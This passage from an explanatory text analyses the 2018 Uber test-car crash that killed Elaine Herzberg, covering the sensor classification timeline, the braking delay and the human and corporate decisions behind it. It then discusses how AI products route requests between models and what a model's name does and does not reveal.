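| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her, and the class becomes "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The class switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The class becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The class returns to "other", and the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The class is "bicycle" again, the system recognizes the danger, and a one-second delay begins |
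| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, and a car at that speed can stop in about 30 metres. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, so it is partly true that "the perception module failed", but that summary doesn't explain why the system made so little use of the detection.

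Each time the class changed, the system discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it couldn't determine that she was moving into the car's path. Its design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second, during which the car travelled roughly 18 metres. Its engineers had added the delay to avoid emergency stops for false alarms. By then the system could no longer avoid the collision, and in that situation it was designed to give a warning and slow the car gradually instead of braking fully.

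The summary would also leave out people's decisions. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving, and had reduced the crew from two operators to one. The remaining operator was looking at a phone. The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road, rather than any software component, as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

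The vehicle's log recorded much more than which components were active, but investigators still needed to know the system's design to interpret it. The log could show the class changing from "other" to "bicycle", but only someone who knew the tracking rules could tell that this change erased Herzberg's path. Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on to find out whether disabling it had mattered. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. As far as the simulation can be trusted, this is good evidence that disabling the system mattered, but other changes could also have saved Herzberg.

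A case report can establish what happened on one occasion and uncover causes that nobody had thought to test. A single case can refute the claim that naming the component always explains the outcome. But a case report can't show how common the problem is, because investigators study crashes, and the same switching between classes may have occurred on many trips that ended safely. It also can't assign each factor a percentage of the blame, because several of the factors may each have been necessary.

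### Which model answered

Some AI products route each request to one of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it also switched models for some sensitive messages and would tell users which model was active if they asked. Microsoft has its own router for developers, and each response includes the name of the model that produced it, according to Microsoft's documentation.

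Language models can be wrong about their own identity, so a name attached by the software that runs them is better evidence of which model answered than the chatbot's own claim. With a reliable name, a user can look up how that model performs on similar tasks. A user who can choose models can also send the same question to another one. If the answers differ consistently over several attempts, the choice of model probably mattered.

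The model's name doesn't show why the router chose it. A user who learns that the reasoning model answered can't tell whether the router classified the question as difficult or sensitive, or reacted to the word "think". If the answer is wrong, the user can't tell from the name alone whether the model misread the question, relied on a bad source or made a reasoning error.
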